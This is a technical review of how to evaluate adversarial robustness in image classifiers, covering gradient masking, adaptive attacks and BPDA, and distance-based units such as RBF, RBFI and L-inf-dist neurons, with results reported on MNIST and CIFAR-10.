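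**A robustness test should plot accuracy against the attack budget until accuracy reaches zero.** With no limit, an attacker can replace the image with a real picture of another class, so accuracy has to reach zero. With a max-norm budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn any image plain grey. Accuracy on ten equally common classes therefore can't exceed 10% at that budget, and a higher figure means the attack is failing.

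**A robustness test should include attacks that don't use the gradient.** Some of these use the network's scores and others only its final answer. They help when the gradient is uninformative. For example, if the loss rises like a staircase, by 1 every 0.01, its gradient is zero on every step. But the loss at two points 0.06 apart differs by 6, which reveals an average slope of 100. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, point out that resisting gradient attacks therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to attackers who know less about the network.

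**Replace awkward derivatives with smooth ones.** Suppose a network first applies a function $g$ that turns each pixel into 0 or 1, then passes the result to a classifier $f$. The derivative of $g$ is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues' method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), computes the network's output with the real $g$ but treats $g$ as the identity function when computing the gradient:

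$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

For other units, the tester can substitute any smooth function that behaves similarly, such as a soft minimum for a minimum. The tester uses the substitute only to calculate the gradient, because using it for the output as well made the attack much weaker or useless in Athalye and colleagues' experiments. If the network includes randomness, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws.

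**A robustness gain should be tested with an adaptive attack, which is one designed for the particular network.** *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, but no single attack would have worked on every one. They were usually simpler than the earlier ones. Tramèr and colleagues identified the part of the network that provided the protection, then chose a loss that was easy to increase and reliably led to a wrong answer. Against a network of stored patterns, for example, an attacker might reduce the distance to the nearest centre of a wrong class, because that distance still has a slope where the unit's output is flat.

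The tester can also check that the attack works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that replaces a network's last layer with a new two-class readout, trained on points around one image. One class contains points well inside the perturbation budget, and the other contains points at its edge. If the readout separates them perfectly, each edge point is an adversarial example, and a good attack should find one. The original attacks on eleven of thirteen defences failed this test. One succeeded only 4% of the time because of a bug in the evaluation code. Fixing the bug and raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 cut that defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

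The test needs adapting for networks without a linear last layer. For a classifier that compares images with stored class prototypes, Zimmermann and colleagues used two of the prototypes as the two classes. A designer of RBF networks could do something similar.

### Warning signs

Most of these signs come from Athalye and colleagues' list. The last two are from Pintor and colleagues, who turned them into automatic checks.

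| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer search is getting stuck |
| Random noise or a gradient-free attack succeeds where the gradient attack fails | The gradient is misleading |
| Accuracy stays up at huge budgets | The attack is failing |
| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The attack is failing or badly tuned |
| Moving the image by 0.001 at random changes the loss by 10% or more on average | The loss is too jagged for a single gradient |
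| The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the attack's progress | The attack needs more steps |

Published papers sometimes contain these signs. Tramèr and colleagues describe a classifier that still had accuracy above zero in its own evaluation on MNIST under attacks with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to erase every digit.

Passing all six checks doesn't prove robustness, and neither do gradients that look meaningful to people. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a model whose gradients closely matched human perception.

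### Why MNIST at 0.3 is weak evidence

Many papers on local networks report results on MNIST with a max-norm budget of 0.3. This budget is easier to defend against than its size suggests, because most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, though it is almost ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, but a threshold at 0.5 turns them back into 0 and 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold, and these lie mostly along the edges of the strokes.

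A network can therefore score well by thresholding its input, without representing digits any differently. The classifier that Galloway and colleagues examined had learned to do roughly this in its first layer. Many local designs include units with thresholds, so they may get the same benefit whether or not locality helps. A useful control is an ordinary network with a fixed threshold in front of it, attacked with BPDA. If the local design does no better than this control, its result is little evidence that locality helps.

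The same trick would destroy much of the information in a colour photograph, where pixel values are spread over the whole range. When a defence had been reported as robust on both MNIST and a larger data set, Athalye and colleagues tested it only on the larger one. MNIST is still useful for finding failures, because a network that fails on it at a budget of 0.3 is unlikely to be robust on harder images at a comparable budget.

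### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all function (k-WTA) keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with k-winners-take-all, with $k$ equal to 10% or 20% of the layer's outputs. The resulting code is sparse but not necessarily local. However, the paper also proves that in a wide enough layer, different training inputs are likely to activate entirely separate sets of units, which is close to giving each input its own units.

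Suppose $k = 2$ and a layer's outputs are 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1. The function keeps 5 and 3.01 and sets the rest to 0. If the third output rises to 3.02, the function keeps it instead of the second, so the second unit falls from 3.01 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 3.02. With ReLU, the only change would have been the third unit's rise of 0.02. If the next layer gives these two units very different weights, its sums jump too.

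Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". They proved that in wide layers even small changes to the input usually alter which units win, so a gradient describes the network only in a tiny region around the image. They argued that training still works because a small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few images, and the loss averages over many. They were aware that BPDA had broken earlier defences of this kind, but knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer.

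These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $k$ at 10% and a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the accuracy Tramèr and colleagues measured when they attacked the released k-WTA models.

| Training and activation | Clean accuracy | Original robust accuracy | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary, k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
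| Adversarial, k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

For the last network, Tramèr and colleagues give the original claim as 50.0%.

The original evaluation used attacks of only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and did not plot accuracy against budget. Its only gradient-free check used transfer attacks, which make adversarial examples for one network and try them on another. Xiao and colleagues found these weaker than direct gradient attacks and took this as a sign against masking. But transfer attacks work well only if the two networks are very similar. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

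Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the lead of the correct class as they moved an image in a random direction. The lead stayed roughly constant, then jumped, even though they changed the input by at most 0.1%. As in the staircase example, the gradient described the slope of each flat stretch but not the jumps between them. They therefore attacked each image in 100 steps, at each step estimating the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 and moving in the direction this gave. This took about two million perturbed images for each image attacked, which the threat model allows because it doesn't limit the attacker's computation.

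k-WTA made the adversarially trained network far worse than its ReLU counterpart. The likely reason is that adversarial training needs an attack that finds adversarial examples to learn from. If k-WTA blocks that attack, the network trains on weak examples and learns to resist only those. The re-test doesn't rule out a benefit from sparse codes in general, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may still improve robustness. It does remove the evidence for this one.

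### The current yardstick

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls AutoAttack the benchmark researchers widely consider most reliable. The leaderboard's best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71% robust accuracy, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Its ordinary network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

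The leading network is very large, and its adversarial training used 300 million additional synthetic images. A small local design should be compared with a network closer to it in size and training data, such as the ResNet-18 trained without extra images that RobustBench lists at 52.48% robust accuracy. It should also be compared with an undefended version of itself. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the 98 robust models on the RobustBench list with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower on average. The newest models on the list date from 2024.

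AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. For a different k-WTA network, it gave 18.50%, but extra restarts, including 30 of the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered the figure to 7.40%. A more recent case is MeanSparse, which adds a sparsifying operation to a network that has already had adversarial training. The operation suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. RobustBench lists results for three such networks, including one on its CIFAR-100 page:

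| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, an apparent gain of one to two points became a small loss once the attack accounted for the new operation. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy, so a designer should check which figure a paper is using. Gains of this size from a new kind of unit are weak evidence of robustness until someone has tried an adaptive attack.

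### Testing inputs that belong to no class

Robust accuracy doesn't measure resistance to fooling examples, which has to be tested with its own inputs, threshold and attack. Uniform noise is the easiest set, since it looks nothing like a photograph. Harder sets include test images with their pixels shuffled, which keep the original brightness values, and blurred noise, which has smooth patches like a real picture. The tester should add real images from other classes, such as house numbers for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Letters are a good choice for a digit classifier, but the tester has to leave out O and any others that a person might read as digits.

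Le's rejection rate uses a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5, so it depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a ten-class network gives one class a logit of 4 on noise and 8 on real images, with all other logits at zero. Its confidence is 0.86 on noise and 0.997 on real images, so it rejects no noise. Halving every logit lowers these figures to 0.45 and 0.86, and the network then rejects all the noise, even though it is no better at telling noise from real images.

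A fairer method is to set the thresholds so that every network rejects the same share, say 5%, of a separate set of real images. Zimmermann and colleagues used this rate for defences that detect attacks. The tester then reports what share of each out-of-class set each network accepts and how accurate it is on the real images it accepts. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off over all thresholds, which shows whether a result depends on one favourable threshold.

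The tester also has to search for inputs that raise the network's confidence. For example, the tester can start from noise and follow the gradient towards each class, as Galloway and colleagues did, and restart many times. An unlimited search may eventually produce a recognisable digit, in which case high confidence is correct. One solution is to limit the change to each pixel, as Hein and colleagues did by allowing changes of up to 0.3 from noise. Another is to leave the search unlimited and ask people whether the results show anything.

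Gradient masking is an even greater risk when searching for fooling examples than for adversarial examples. An RBF network's output is nearly flat far from its centres, so a search that starts from noise may never move. The tester should therefore also start from a real image, where confidence is high, and change it step by step while the network accepts it. If the image becomes unrecognisable before the network rejects it, the search has found a fooling example.

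When a network can reject uncertain inputs, an attack succeeds only if the network accepts the input and answers wrongly. Some evaluations use attacks that don't try to get the input accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues re-tested a detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 99%, whose original evaluation had attacked only the classifier. Their attack also made the network's internal activity match its activity on an input that the detector accepted, and robust accuracy fell below 12%.

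## Building units that respond only near a stored pattern

The simplest unit that responds only near a stored pattern is the Gaussian RBF unit. Its output, $e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, depends only on the distance $r$ from its centre. It is 1 at the centre, 0.61 one width ($\sigma$) away and 0.01 three widths away. An RBF classifier places a unit on each training image $x_l$ and adds up their outputs with a separate set of weights for each class:

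$$f_k(x) = \sum_l a_{kl}\, e^{-\|x - x_l\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

### How far is far enough

Far from every training image, all the terms in this sum are close to zero. The class scores are then almost equal, and softmax gives nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues calculated the distance at which this happens. Let $r_{\min}$ be the distance to the nearest training image, and let $S$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |a_{jl} - a_{kl}|$ for any two classes $j$ and $k$. No two scores can differ by more than $S e^{-r_{\min}^2/2\sigma^2}$. With $K$ classes, every probability is therefore within $\tau$ of $1/K$ whenever

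$$r_{\min}^2 \;\ge\; 2\sigma^2 \ln\!\left(\frac{S}{\ln(1 + K\tau)}\right)$$

For ten classes, $S = 100$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the required distance is 3.7 widths. Making the weights a hundred times larger raises it only to 4.8 widths, because the exponential shrinks quickly. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the confidence in one class approaches 1 along almost every ray.

The guarantee depends on the width $\sigma$. Two MNIST images can't be more than 28 apart, so with $\sigma = 8$ no image is as far as 3.7 widths from the training data, and the theorem doesn't apply to any of them. It also doesn't cover adversarial examples, which are close to real images by definition. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as an important open problem.

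### Wrong, but not confident

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST using FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A linear classifier under the same attack misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The RBF network never gave any class a probability above one half on random noise images, whereas the linear classifier did so on 59.8% of them.

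Softmax could not produce a confidence of 1.2%, because its largest probability over ten classes is always at least 10%. Here each class's probability is computed independently, so all ten can be low at once.

FGSM is designed to make the correct answer less likely, which is easier than making a wrong answer confident. But there is reason to expect low confidence under stronger attacks too. Suppose an image differs from the centre of a wrong class by 1 in each of $m$ pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.25 can reduce each difference to 0.75, which cuts the squared distance to 56% of the original. If the unit's output was $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005, the best possible attack raises it to $e^{-5.6}$, or 0.004. Confident errors remain difficult to produce as long as the centres of different classes are far apart.

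Goodfellow and colleagues describe their RBF network as "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in this limited sense. Its 55.4% error rate would still be unacceptable to anyone who needs the right answer. Rejecting uncertain inputs would also mean rejecting many clean digits, because the network's average confidence on them is only 60.6%.

### Why narrow units generalise poorly and are hard to stack

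RBF units tolerate very little variation in how an object appears. If a digit 1 is drawn as a stroke two pixels wide and 20 tall, moving it two pixels sideways flips 80 pixels between black and white, a Euclidean distance of 8.9. An FGSM step with a budget of 0.25 has a length of at most 7. A unit narrow enough to reject the attacked digit would therefore also reject the shifted one, although a person would call both a 1. An RBF unit rarely responds to the wrong inputs but misses many of the right ones, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe as a trade-off between precision and recall.

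Adding layers could let a network learn to tolerate shifts, but RBF layers are hard to train. A Gaussian unit's slope is more than 30,000 times smaller at five widths from its centre than at one. A unit whose centre starts in the wrong place therefore gets almost no gradient to correct it, and each further layer multiplies that gradient by another small slope. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deep networks with RBF or other quadratic units. Every network that was curved enough to resist attacks had a high error rate on its training set.

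### Moving the distances to the last layer

One compromise is to let ordinary layers learn the features and use distances only for the final decision. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, had an output layer of this kind, but softmax later replaced it because it was easier to train. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, brought it back with an option to reject an input. If $f(x)$ is the list of features, the distance to class $k$ is

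$$d_k(x) = \|A_k^\top f(x) + b_k\|_p^p$$

where the matrix $A_k$ and the vector $b_k$ are learned, and $p$ is 1 or 2. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance, but rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold $T$. For an image of class $y$, the training loss is

$$d_y(x) + \sum_{j \ne y} \max\big(0,\ \lambda - d_j(x)\big)$$

This loss pulls the image towards its own class and pushes it away from each wrong class until the distance reaches $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 550$, a distance of 20 to the correct class and distances of 600 and 500 to two wrong classes, the loss is $20 + 0 + 50 = 70$. The loss uses the distances directly instead of their exponentials, so the gradient doesn't vanish far from a centre.

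With two convolutional layers and no rejection, the network reached 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.06% for the same layers with softmax. Habib Zadeh and colleagues set the threshold so that the network accepted and correctly classified either 98% or 95% of clean digits. They attacked 100 test images, aiming for each of the nine wrong digits in turn. The table gives the average number of wrong digits each attack reached per image. The last column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel for L-BFGS, an attack that searches for a small change with a given effect.

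| Network | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Change under L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| RBF, 98% accuracy | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.072 |
| RBF, 95% accuracy | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.063 |
| Softmax, trained with noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
| RBF with noise, 98% accuracy | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.116 |
| RBF with noise, 95% accuracy | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

Without noise in training, the RBF network looks better than softmax under FGSM but worse under the iterated attack. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the attacks did not share a fixed budget. Successful iterated attacks changed the RBF network's images by an average of 0.175 per pixel, compared with 0.050 for softmax. The L-BFGS column is more informative. This attack often succeeded against both kinds of network, but it needed changes about one and a half times as large to fool the RBF network at 98% accuracy. The advantage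 is real but modest, and it was measured on very few images.

The RBF layer made more difference when the attack started from random noise. With noise in training and 98% clean accuracy, the RBF network classified the noise as a chosen digit only after a change of 0.089 per pixel, compared with 0.010 for the softmax network. Habib Zadeh and colleagues say a faint digit is sometimes visible in the resulting images, but they did not ask other people to judge them.

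The attack can work because the network measures distance between features rather than images. The accepted region around a centre is small in feature space, but the earlier layers may map unrelated images into it. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest training on examples that belong to no class. Hein and colleagues' theorem would apply to this network only if its earlier layers kept unfamiliar images away from the centres.

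### Local responses between ordinary layers

A designer can also keep the weighted sums and change what follows them. Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, replaced ReLU with functions that fall off on both sides of zero:

$$e^{-z^2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max(0,\ 1 - |z|)$$

Here $z$ is the unit's weighted sum. In an ordinary digit classifier, these sums clustered around typical values on real digits, while noise often produced unusual ones. The new units were therefore designed to suppress sums that are unusually large, whether positive or negative.

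These units are local along only one direction. An input change of any size leaves the response the same if it doesn't change $z$. The active region is therefore a slab between two parallel planes, and the network has to combine many slabs to enclose a bounded region. An attacker can still move $z$ with small changes that add up across all the inputs, exactly as in an ordinary unit.

Zhao and Griffin's best network misclassified 7.3% of MNIST digits altered by a single gradient step of 0.25, compared with 93.4% for an ordinary network. They call the 7.3% an accuracy, but it is an error rate. On unaltered digits, the new network's error rate was 1.5% and the ordinary network's was 0.9%. On CIFAR-10, with a step of 0.03, the new network misclassified 38.8% of photographs and the ordinary one 88.5%, although the new network already misclassified 22.6% of unaltered photographs.

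These results are hard to trust because the attack takes only a single step from the original image. Zhao and Griffin argue that small gradients force an attacker to make large changes, but this is true only if the gradients stay small along the whole path. A unit using $\max(0, 1 - |z|)$ has zero gradient at $z = 1.5$, but it becomes active when $z$ moves to 0.9. A single step can't find such changes, but an attack with several steps and random starts could.

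The network also rejected every random noise image, even after a gradient step of up to 0.20 on MNIST. This was partly because the training data included digits with random noise added and noisy copies of the average training image labelled as nonsense. Zhao and Griffin found that the same training made even the ordinary network fairly good at rejecting noise on MNIST, though less so on CIFAR-10.

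A third compromise adds RBF units alongside the usual features. In *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019) inserted a block of RBF units after each convolutional layer. At every position in the image, the block compares the list of filter responses $f$ with several learned centres $c_k$:

$$\phi_k = \exp\!\Big(-\beta_k\,(f - c_k)^\top \Psi^{-1} (f - c_k)\Big)$$

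The learned matrix $\Psi$ lets a unit be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Older RBF networks usually fixed the centres first, by clustering the training data, and then fitted the output weights. Here, training adjusts the centres, widths and convolutional filters together.

The network passes both the block's output and the original filter responses to the next layer. This helps training because the gradient can bypass the RBF units, but large filter responses can bypass them too. The final layer still receives ordinary features, so nothing forces the network's confidence to fall on inputs far from the training data.

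These are the accuracies on MNIST, where the ordinary network scored 99.30% on clean digits and the RBF version 99.42%:

| Attack | Steps | Budget | Ordinary | With RBF blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.3 | 9.7% | 85.8% |
| Iterated FGSM | 5 | 0.3 | 0.7% | 78.9% |
| Iterated with momentum | 10 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 64.3% |
| PGD | 40 | 0.1 | 13.7% | 81.6% |
| SPSA, gradient-free | – | 0.3 | 32.0% | 70.9% |

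Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues checked for gradient masking, and their network passed several of the usual tests, such as iterated attacks working better than FGSM. But accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.9% to 64.3% as the number of steps increased, and there is no reason to think it would have stopped falling after ten. PGD did more damage than FGSM with a third of the other attacks' budget. Forty steps at 0.3 would probably have lowered accuracy well below 64.3%.

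On chest X-rays, a five-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 74% to zero but left the RBF version at 65%. The task had two classes and 200 test images, and five attack steps are too few to establish robustness.

### A unit whose response depends on one input at a time

All these designs still combine changes from many inputs. In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, de Alfaro (2018) avoided this by measuring distance with the max norm. An RBFI unit, named for the infinity norm (another name for the max norm), outputs

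$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\max_i \big(u_i (x_i - w_i)\big)^2\Big)$$

The list $w$ is the stored pattern. Each $u_i \ge 0$ sets how closely the input must match the pattern at position $i$, and a value near zero makes that position almost irrelevant. Only the worst mismatch affects the output. If $u_i = 3$ for every pixel, the output is above one half when all pixels are within 0.28 of their stored values, so the unit responds inside a box. The elliptical units used in fuzzy-logic networks also scale each input separately, but they add the mismatches.

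De Alfaro calls this an And unit because every relevant input has to match the stored pattern. An Or unit outputs $1 - \mathcal{N}(x)$, so it switches on when at least one relevant input differs. It is off near its stored pattern and on almost everywhere else, so it is the opposite of local in input space.

The RBF theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that alternates And and Or layers. When an image is far from every pattern stored in the first And layer, all the units in that layer output nearly zero. The later layers then receive the same input for every such image and produce the same class scores. These scores don't keep growing as the image moves farther from the stored patterns, but nothing in the design makes them equal, so the network could give the same confident answer for every unfamiliar image.

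### The steepest slope

De Alfaro measures a unit's sensitivity as the largest change in output per unit of max-norm change in the input, for very small changes. For an And unit, only one input matters at a time. If $t$ is that input's distance from its stored value and $u$ its scaling factor, the slope is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, e^{-(ut)^2} = -2u^2 t\, e^{-(ut)^2}$$

Its size is greatest when $ut = 1/\sqrt{2}$. Substituting this value gives

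$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2}{e}}\; \max_i u_i \approx 0.86\, \max_i u_i$$

De Alfaro's paper prints the square of this, $(2/e) \max_i u_i^2$. That can't be right, because doubling $u$ halves the curve's width and so doubles its slope, while the printed formula would quadruple it. The error seems to be only in the text. For a four-layer network with every scaling factor at its limit of 3, the correct formula gives a bound of $(0.86 \times 3)^4 \approx 44$, and the paper reports 43.72. The printed formula would give about 1,900.

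The sensitivity of a ReLU unit is the sum of its absolute weights, $\sum_i |w_i|$. This sum grows with the number of inputs, and is 39.2 for the earlier example of a unit that reads all 784 pixels of a digit. The RBFI unit's sensitivity is 2.6 when $u = 3$, however many inputs it has. An ordinary Gaussian RBF unit's sensitivity grows only with the square root of the number of inputs.

A sensitivity of 2.6 isn't small for a unit whose output ranges only from 0 to 1. If a black pixel matches its stored value exactly, raising it by 0.3 lowers the output from 1 to 0.44. For the whole network, a bound of 43.72 with a budget of 0.3 allows a change of 13, which places no useful limit on outputs between 0 and 1. The bounds are also poor predictors of robustness. De Alfaro reduced a ReLU network's bound from about 275,000 to 215 by penalising large weights, and FGSM still fooled it easily.

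### Training with substitute derivatives

An RBFI unit is hard to train with its true gradient. Its exponential is flat far from the stored pattern, and the maximum passes a gradient to only one input. De Alfaro therefore computes the network's output normally but replaces two derivatives during training. If $z$ is the squared mismatch, the derivative of $e^{-z}$ changes as follows:

$$-e^{-z} \quad \longrightarrow \quad -\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + z}}$$

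At $z = 9$, the true derivative is 0.0001 in size and the substitute is 0.32, so a unit far from the input can still learn. For the maximum $y$ of several values $z_i$, the true derivative is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others. The substitute is $e^{z_i - y}$, which also passes some of the signal to inputs close to the maximum.

With the true gradient, a network with three layers of 512 units and ten output units reached 86.35% accuracy on MNIST. The substitute gradients raised this to 96.79% and also made a six-layer network trainable, with 95.53% accuracy. To de Alfaro's surprise, ordinary RBF units were harder to train than RBFI units even with these techniques, especially in deep networks. The arrangement of And and Or units hardly mattered, although de Alfaro had expected alternating layers to be better.

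The same substitute gradients would help an attacker using BPDA. De Alfaro doesn't specify whether the attacks followed the true gradient or the substitute, so a re-test should use both.

### The MNIST results and the weak PGD attack

De Alfaro compared three kinds of network with the same layer sizes, all trained on clean digits. Sigmoid units pass their weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped curve. The table gives accuracy with a budget of 0.3.

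| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |
| RBFI | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% | 96.23% |

The RBFI network lost less than four percentage points of accuracy under every attack, but the ReLU results show that the PGD attack was badly flawed. PGD can make any change that FGSM can, and it had 100 steps and 20 random starts, so it should have fooled the ReLU network at least as often. Instead, it left that network's accuracy at 67.40%, even though iterated FGSM had found adversarial examples within the budget for almost every digit.

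De Alfaro attributes this to the version of PGD used, which followed the gradient itself instead of its sign. It mainly moved the pixels with the largest gradients, while FGSM moved every pixel by the full budget. If PGD missed about two thirds of the digits on a network that is easy to attack, its failure on the RBFI network is weak evidence of robustness. FGSM and iterated FGSM don't make up for this, because they depend on a gradient that de Alfaro says carries little information for RBFI units. De Alfaro acknowledges that the figure of about 93% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

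The comparison with adversarial training has the same weakness, because networks trained on a weak attack are a poor baseline for the new design. De Alfaro trained ReLU networks on PGD examples and found that they did best under PGD but poorly under FGSM.

MNIST also favours RBFI units. De Alfaro limited $u$ to 3 because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. With $u = 3$ and a stored value of 0, a black pixel raised to 0.3 gives an output of 0.44, while a white pixel lowered to 0.7 gives 0.01. The first layer can therefore act much like a threshold on each pixel, which is already a good defence on MNIST. Raising the limit to 10 made the network less robust, although a penalty on sensitivity recovered most of the lost robustness. No single limit is likely to work so well on photographs.

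De Alfaro mixed each digit with 30% noise and checked whether the network still recognised the digit, so this test doesn't show how the network treats inputs that belong to no class.

### From attacks to proofs

Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019), in *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, settled part of the question by calculating a lower bound. They renamed the unit MWD, for "max of weighted distance", and calculated the range of values each unit could take under any attack within a given budget. For a unit with $u = 3$ and a stored pixel value of 0, a budget of 0.2 allows outputs between 0.70 and 1 if the actual pixel is black, and between 0.0001 and 0.003 if it is white. The ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next, and a digit counts as safe if the correct class scores highest for every combination of values in the final ranges.

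A network of these units provably keeps its accuracy above 83% on MNIST under any attack with a perturbation budget of 0.2, while known attacks reduced a ReLU network to below 5%. Gradient masking can't inflate a proven bound, so the units' robustness at that budget is real. The cause is less certain, because an ordinary network whose inputs first pass through a fixed threshold might achieve a similar guarantee on MNIST.

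A still simpler unit drops the exponential. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, used

$$\|x - w\|_\infty + b$$

If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, the distance can't change by more than $\epsilon$. The same is true of each later layer, so the limit stays at $\epsilon$ however deep the network is, whereas each layer of de Alfaro's network could multiply the change by 2.6. The class scores are the negatives of the final distances, so an attack can lower the correct score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise another by at most $\epsilon$. The answer is therefore safe whenever the correct score leads by more than $2\epsilon$, which can be checked in a single pass through the network.

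Zhang and colleagues had to smooth the gradients to train these units, much as de Alfaro did. With a small ordinary network on top, they reached a certified accuracy of 93.09% on MNIST at 0.3 and 35.42% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder. The MNIST figure is almost the same as de Alfaro's PGD result, but it is a guaranteed minimum, while the PGD result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

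These units also limit overconfidence, though less than Gaussian units do. By the triangle inequality, an input's distances to two stored patterns can't differ by more than the distance between the patterns. So in a network made only of these units, the gap between two class scores stops growing as the input moves outward along a ray, but it may not shrink to zero.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that two layers of these units are enough for 100% certified accuracy on a finite data set. The construction gives every example its own unit in the first layer, so the code is purely local. The network memorises the examples, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a new image that isn't close to one of them.

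### Distance-based classifiers in 2026

Some recent work uses RBF units for reasons other than robustness. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, uses them because their centres and widths are easier to interpret than ordinary weights. But Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues tested the original idea with modern attacks in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026). A kernel machine classifies an input by adding up its similarities to the training examples. With a Gaussian kernel, it is the RBF classifier in Hein and colleagues' theorem.

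They used PGD and one of the gradient attacks from AutoAttack, and kept the lower accuracy. They also ran a gradient-free attack and found no sign of gradient masking in these classifiers. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format as MNIST, they compared several models with a budget of 40/255, or about 0.16:

| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
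| Gaussian kernel, hinge loss | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, squared-error loss | 12.5% |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |

The best kernel classifier did far better than either neural network, but two others that also used Gaussian units did worse, so Gaussian units alone are not enough. The training loss and the kernel width also matter. Yadav and colleagues tuned the width separately for each model, and in further tests they found that narrower kernels were more robust. They cite an earlier study that found Gaussian kernel classifiers weren't robust, and attribute their own better results to proper tuning.

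The classifiers with logistic loss had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. The adversarially trained networks may have faced an unusually large perturbation budget, since Yadav and colleagues used 8/255 to train such networks for their Fashion-MNIST comparison. Both gradient attacks used the cross-entropy loss, so it would be useful to add an attack based on score differences.

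The advantage shrank on photographs. Kernel classifiers beat fully connected networks by up to four percentage points in four of five two-class problems from CIFAR-10. A small convolutional network did about as well as the kernel classifiers under a Euclidean budget and better than them under a max-norm budget.

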